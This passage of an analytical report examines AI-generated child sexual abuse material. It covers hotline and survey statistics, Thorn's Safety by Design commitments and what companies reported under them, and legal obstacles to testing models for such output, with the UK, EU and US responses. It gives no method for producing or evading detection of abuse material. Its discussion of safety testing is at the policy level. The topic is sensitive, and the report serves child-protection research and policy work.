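| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | – |
| Images and videos | about 7,000 | 8,029 | – |

The figures for reports and videos come from IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The approximate totals for 2024 are calculated from IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (2026), which lists 8,029 items for 2025, a 14% increase on 2024.

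That 14% is the net result of two large changes in opposite directions. Videos went from almost none to more than 3,400, while still images fell by about a third. The IWF does not mention the fall in its headlines about record levels. People may have made or shared fewer still images, but analysts may also have failed to recognise more of them, or spent more of their time on video. Chance also affects the totals, because a single report can lead to dozens of images. The average report yielded about 36 items in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

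The newest figures need the same caution. The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). The comparison uses 4,512 images for 2025, slightly fewer than in the IWF's annual data. The rise is steep, but 2025 was a low year. The count for those six months is somewhat lower than the total for 2024, so the rate has not quite doubled in two years. The new count also excludes videos, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), and videos had been increasing fastest.

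AI-generated videos are also more severe than other videos. The IWF placed 2,233 of the 3,443 AI-generated videos, or 65%, in Category A, the most serious of three legal categories, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). The share for other videos was 43%, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Videos*. The gap was smaller for still images, at 23% for AI-generated images and 15% for others. The IWF is concerned that AI tools are making more extreme material possible. This is plausible, but the difference could also depend partly on where its analysts found the videos.

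AI-generated images still made up only 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that the IWF recorded in 2025.

### What children report

Hotline counts miss images that nobody reports or finds, such as those that circulate only among classmates. Surveys can capture some of these cases. The Columbia team cites Thorn's finding that 1 in 17 adolescents (about 6%) report being victims of deepfake sexual imagery, meaning realistic fakes made with AI.

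The assessment gives no country, sample size or question for this finding, although it appears beside NCMEC's and the IWF's figures in a report on global trends. The missing question matters most because a teenager might answer yes if someone made a fake image, shared one or only threatened to. Some victims will also never learn that an image exists, and a single survey cannot show whether the problem is growing. Without these details, the finding suggests only that such abuse is not rare among the young people Thorn surveyed, and it should not be applied to adolescents worldwide. It is also easy to confuse with the assessment's figure from Snap's survey of teenagers and young adults, in which about one in four had encountered AI-generated sexual images. Snap asked about seeing such images, whoever they showed.

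Reports from children give the IWF some evidence of a trend. Report Remove, a service that helps under-18s in the UK get sexual images of themselves taken offline, received 397 reports in 2025 in which the child believed someone had faked or altered the image. InternetUA puts the latest 2026 count at 420. The children may sometimes be mistaken about how an image was made, and some of the rise may come from greater awareness of the service. NCMEC has firmer evidence of harm, though not of a trend. It knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM in 2024 and 2025, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

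### Which trends the data support

The rise in AI-generated video is the best-supported trend in these figures. Analysts checked each item. A few large finds may have contributed to the increase from 13 to 3,443 videos, but it is too large to dismiss as a change in how they count.

AI-related reports to NCMEC have very probably risen too. Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC received about 330,000 in 2025, nearly five times the 67,000 for 2024. The 2024 figure may still include Amazon's reports, in which case the increase was even larger. It is harder to judge how much of the increase comes from more abuse, since more companies now offer AI tools and look for misuse of them.

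The evidence on still images is mixed, with a fall in 2025 and a sharp rise in 2026. No evidence supports the 64-fold increase implied by the Alliance's half-year figures. The Alliance's 1,325% increase is arithmetically correct, but it counts all reports with some link to AI, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 2024 reports like the one for 2025.

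## Preventing AI models from producing abuse material

Hotlines and police can act on AI-generated CSAM only after someone has made it. Thorn has led the best-known attempt to stop AI models from producing it. On 23 April 2024 it launched Safety by Design principles with All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology. Thorn (2024) named nine companies that had committed to them: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. In an update that July, Thorn (2024) listed Amazon as a tenth April signatory and announced that Invoke, which makes image-generation software, had also joined.

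Eight companies helped Thorn and All Tech Is Human write the paper behind the principles. Three of them, the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the developer Inflection and the outsourcing company Teleperformance, are not signatories. Teleperformance committed only to helping its clients meet the principles. Hugging Face's absence matters most because a hosting site can remove a harmful model after its developer has released it.

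### What the principles ask

The principles follow a model through three stages:

| Stage | What companies commit to do |
|---|---|
| Develop | Keep CSAM out of training data |
| | Test models for their ability to produce abuse material |
| | Make AI-generated content identifiable |
| Deploy | Block abusive requests and content, and let users report problems |
| | Assess models before hosting them |
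| | Publish information about each model's child safety measures |
| Maintain | Remove harmful models and "nudify" services from platforms and search results |
| | Invest in research and new safeguards |
| | Fight CSAM of every kind on their platforms |

Removing CSAM from training data is necessary but not sufficient, because some models can still produce it by combining what they have learned from separate, legal images. Companies therefore commit to addressing the risk of training a model on both depictions of children and adult sexual content. Marking AI-generated content is meant to help the police, who might otherwise spend time searching for a child who does not exist.

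Like the Voluntary Principles, these commitments set no numerical targets. But they come with a paper with detailed recommendations for each type of company, and the signatories agreed to publish their progress.

### What the companies reported

*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) is Thorn's first annual progress report, covering April 2024 to April 2025. Eight companies answered Thorn's survey. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI provided only links to reports they had already published. Thorn did not verify any of the information.

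Companies could also let Thorn compare their actions with their commitments. The report contains such comparisons for only four companies: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI. It does not list gaps for Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, whose products reach far more people, but they may still have some.

Companies differed in how they checked their training data for CSAM. Google found CSAM while preparing datasets in 2025 and reported it to NCMEC. Anthropic was still setting up hash matching for its training data a year after signing, although its models did not generate images. Mistral AI reported checking 100% of its datasets, but it had used a general filter for adult content. Portnoff and Simpson caution that such a filter can miss some features of CSAM.

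Testing also varied. Google wrote more than 19,000 test prompts on child safety and evaluated over 700,000 responses in 2024. Anthropic reported testing all its models. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, had held only two trial exercises, though nobody outside the company can use its models and staff review everything the models produce.

OpenAI described the fullest set of controls on a finished product. It scans uploads and outputs with Thorn's software and its own, and staff review every image or video the software flags. It also uses the IWF's list of web addresses to keep known abuse sites out of ChatGPT's search results.

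Civitai, which hosts image models made by other people, detected 338,292 prompts that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation. It sent NCMEC 191 reports of AI-generated CSAM, one for each image it confirmed. Invoke detected 3,302 such prompts and sent NCMEC 3,302 reports. It seems that Civitai reported images while Invoke reported attempts to generate them. The same inconsistency makes NCMEC's AI figures hard to interpret.

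Invoke and Civitai also apply hash matching to the models themselves. Thorn keeps a list of hashes of models it has verified were built to produce CSAM, and Invoke blocks any upload that matches. Civitai has its own list, and reported removing 258 such models and stopping 380 attempts to upload one. As with images, hash matching catches only models that someone has already identified. Civitai did not test new models before hosting them, and relied largely on users to report dangerous ones. It blamed a lack of automated tools and computing power, and hoped to launch a trial system later in 2025.

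The main gaps that Thorn found in the four companies' work were:

| Company | Steps not yet taken by April 2025 |
|---|---|
| Civitai | Assessing models before hosting them, or those already on the site; consistently finding "nudify" tools |
| Invoke | Detecting abuse images that users upload or generate; deterring misuse of its open-source version |
| Metaphysic | Regular testing of its models for this risk |
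| Mistral AI | Checking its models' output for abuse material; finding out what safeguards its supplier of image generation uses |

None of the four had made sure that its method of marking AI-generated content would withstand deliberate misuse.

In a summary published alongside its report *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn cites hundreds of thousands of blocked attempts and hundreds of withdrawn models as proof that the approach is effective. The evidence does not support so strong a claim, because Civitai alone probably accounts for much of both totals, and the number of blocked attempts does not show how many other attempts succeeded.

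Thorn is more convincing on what is missing, and its main concern is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It wants developers to give these the same protections as their closed models, including clean training data and documented testing. A company can't monitor prompts on somebody else's computer, so most of an open model's protection has to be in place before release. Invoke, for example, admitted that it cannot fully control how people use its open-source version. The IWF thinks the wider availability of open-source video models may have contributed to the jump in AI-generated abuse videos in 2025.

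Thorn also advises developers to clean their data with specialised CSAM detection tools. It makes such tools itself and so stands to gain from this advice, but there is good reason to follow it because general filters are weak.

No second annual report seems to have followed, but Thorn has worked to spread the principles beyond the companies that signed them. It led a working group at the IEEE, the engineering body behind the Wi-Fi standard, to turn them into a recommended practice, and in September 2025 the group voted to put its draft to a ballot. That December, Thorn (2025) announced a safety protocol written with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI. The protocol covers training, deployment, hosting and moderation, and adds newer practices to the original recommendations. It is voluntary guidance for developers and hosting services.

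### Why testing can be a crime

The commitment to test models applies only "within the bounds of law", which seriously limits testing. A tester who gets a model to produce CSAM has created illegal material, and good intentions are not generally a defence. Meta told Thorn that US federal law forbids creating CSAM, or attempting to, even to test a safety system. The company therefore tests for related violations and believes this is highly effective, but it cannot directly check whether its models can produce CSAM.

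The UK government accepted that its own law had the same problem. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, the Home Office minister Hanson (2025) explained that developers could not tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked. He proposed a defence for testers authorised by a minister. An earlier version of the bill had covered only tools that generate abuse images. The new version also covered text, such as advice on grooming, as well as extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

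The plan was to let selected AI companies and child safety organisations examine models. A separate group would protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support testers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025).

The UK government had only proposed an amendment when some coverage, including Greenberg's *UK Gov Approves Testing of AI to Curb Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, reported that it had approved charities and technology firms to test AI systems. The bill became the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* on 29 April 2026, but the Act does not itself authorise anyone to run these tests. It lets the minister authorise testers through regulations. The government's factsheet of 11 May, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), names no authorised testers. Until regulations are in force, a company that tests a model in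 this way runs the same legal risk as before.

The IWF would be a natural choice of tester because its analysts already assess this material. Its chief executive, Kerry Smith, said the plan "could be a vital step" towards making AI products safe before release. The IWF also supplied much of the government's evidence for the wider law. The factsheet cites the IWF's discovery of a web page with links to models that reproduced the likeness of 128 named victims of abuse.

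### What the IWF wants beyond testing

The IWF's main criticism of the UK plan is that companies still have no duty to test their models or share the results. It made the same point to the EU in March 2026, writing that "Permitting testing is not the same as requiring it." It wants developers to have to assess every AI system before release, and to use its list of more than 3 million hashes to keep known CSAM out of training data.

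The objection to voluntary testing is sound, because the developers most likely to volunteer are those that already take the risk seriously. But the UK was sensible to introduce the legal defence first, because a government can hardly require companies to run tests that it treats as a crime.

The IWF also calls for a ban on nudification tools, for which it sees no positive use. It wants EU legislation to criminalise all AI-generated CSAM, including material made only for personal use, as well as the tools designed to produce it.

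### The law in late 2026

The UK already prohibited making, possessing and sharing AI-generated CSAM. The 2026 Act will also make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a model for generating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. This provision had not come into force as of August 2026. Another section, *Purported intimate image generators*, makes it an offence to make or supply nudification tools, which meets one of the IWF's demands.

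The offence on image generators targets people who adapt models for abuse. It does not penalise a developer whose general-purpose model turns out to be easy to misuse. Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* could reach such developers. It lets the government extend duties under the Online Safety Act to AI services, including those based abroad. These could include duties to deal with illegal AI-generated content and to report abuse material, with fines for companies that fail to comply. The power took effect in April, but it imposes nothing until ministers make regulations. By 31 December 2026, they must either present a draft to Parliament or report on their progress. The section defines an AI service as an internet service, so it may not cover a model that someone downloads and runs at home.

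AI-generated CSAM is still not illegal in some EU member states, according to the IWF. In June 2026, negotiators reached political agreement on a criminal law directive meant to close this gap. Member states must write the directive into national law before it applies to offenders, so differences between countries are likely to persist for some time.

Another approach is regulation through the EU's AI Act. Thorn contributed to the Act's code of practice and says its input helped secure requirements that companies document how they remove CSAM from training data and treat the material as a systemic risk. In March 2026, however, the IWF was still asking the EU to recognise the creation of CSAM as a systemic risk and to back the voluntary codes with binding obligations. Proposals to ban nudification tools were then advancing in both the European Parliament and the Council, after an outcry in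 January over Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

The EU has meanwhile made detection harder by letting a temporary exemption from its privacy rules lapse in April 2026. The exemption had allowed companies to look for CSAM voluntarily. Without it, they are unsure whether they may scan messages for any CSAM, including AI-generated material. The IWF (2026) has campaigned to restore the exemption.

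In the US, federal law covers computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from real CSAM. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes of adults or children without consent, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. These laws deal with the images and their publication, but they do not require developers to test a model before release, and they leave in place the prohibition that Meta described. In October 2025 Thorn was still urging legislators to allow safe partnerships for testing.

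### The Alliance's part

The Alliance has no documented role in Thorn's initiative. Thorn does not credit it with helping to write the principles, or mention it in announcing the protocol with the AI Security Institute. The two organisations have other ties, such as Thorn's chief executive sitting on the Alliance's board, so informal influence is possible.

The Alliance has promoted the same ideas. Its 2025 Prevention Framework recommends safety by design and cites Thorn's checklist as an example. The citation may bring the checklist to governments and smaller companies that Thorn would not otherwise reach, but it does not oblige them to use it. The Alliance also campaigned on the issue with a film, *Protect Us*.

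On its AI page, the WeProtect Global Alliance asks companies to build safeguards into their tools and governments to treat real and synthetic abuse material equally in law. Its position is close to the IWF's but much less specific. The Alliance does not say on the page whether equal treatment should extend to drawings and cartoons, or whether developers should have to test their models. A general position gives legislators little to put into a bill, but it is easier for more than 100 governments and a large group of technology companies to support.

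The Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence, launched in Geneva on 7 July 2026 at a UN meeting on AI governance, also brings governments and industry together on this subject, as the Alliance does. Its founding UN members include UNICEF, the human rights office and the International Telecommunication Union, and 17 countries had joined by the launch, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children's rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). Canada was the only one of the five countries behind the Voluntary Principles to have joined by then.

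The coalition covers a wider range of issues than the Alliance. Starting from the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, it deals with how AI affects children's education, creativity and inclusion as well as their safety. Its members have committed to giving children a say in how AI systems are designed and overseen. The Alliance concentrates on sexual exploitation and abuse, has far more governments as members, and has worked with the companies involved for years.

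Both organisations rely on persuasion and shared evidence, so their work could easily overlap. UNICEF is well placed to prevent this because it is a founder of the coalition and has a representative on the Alliance's board. The launch announcement names only UN bodies and countries, so the Alliance may have joined as a civil society member without being named.
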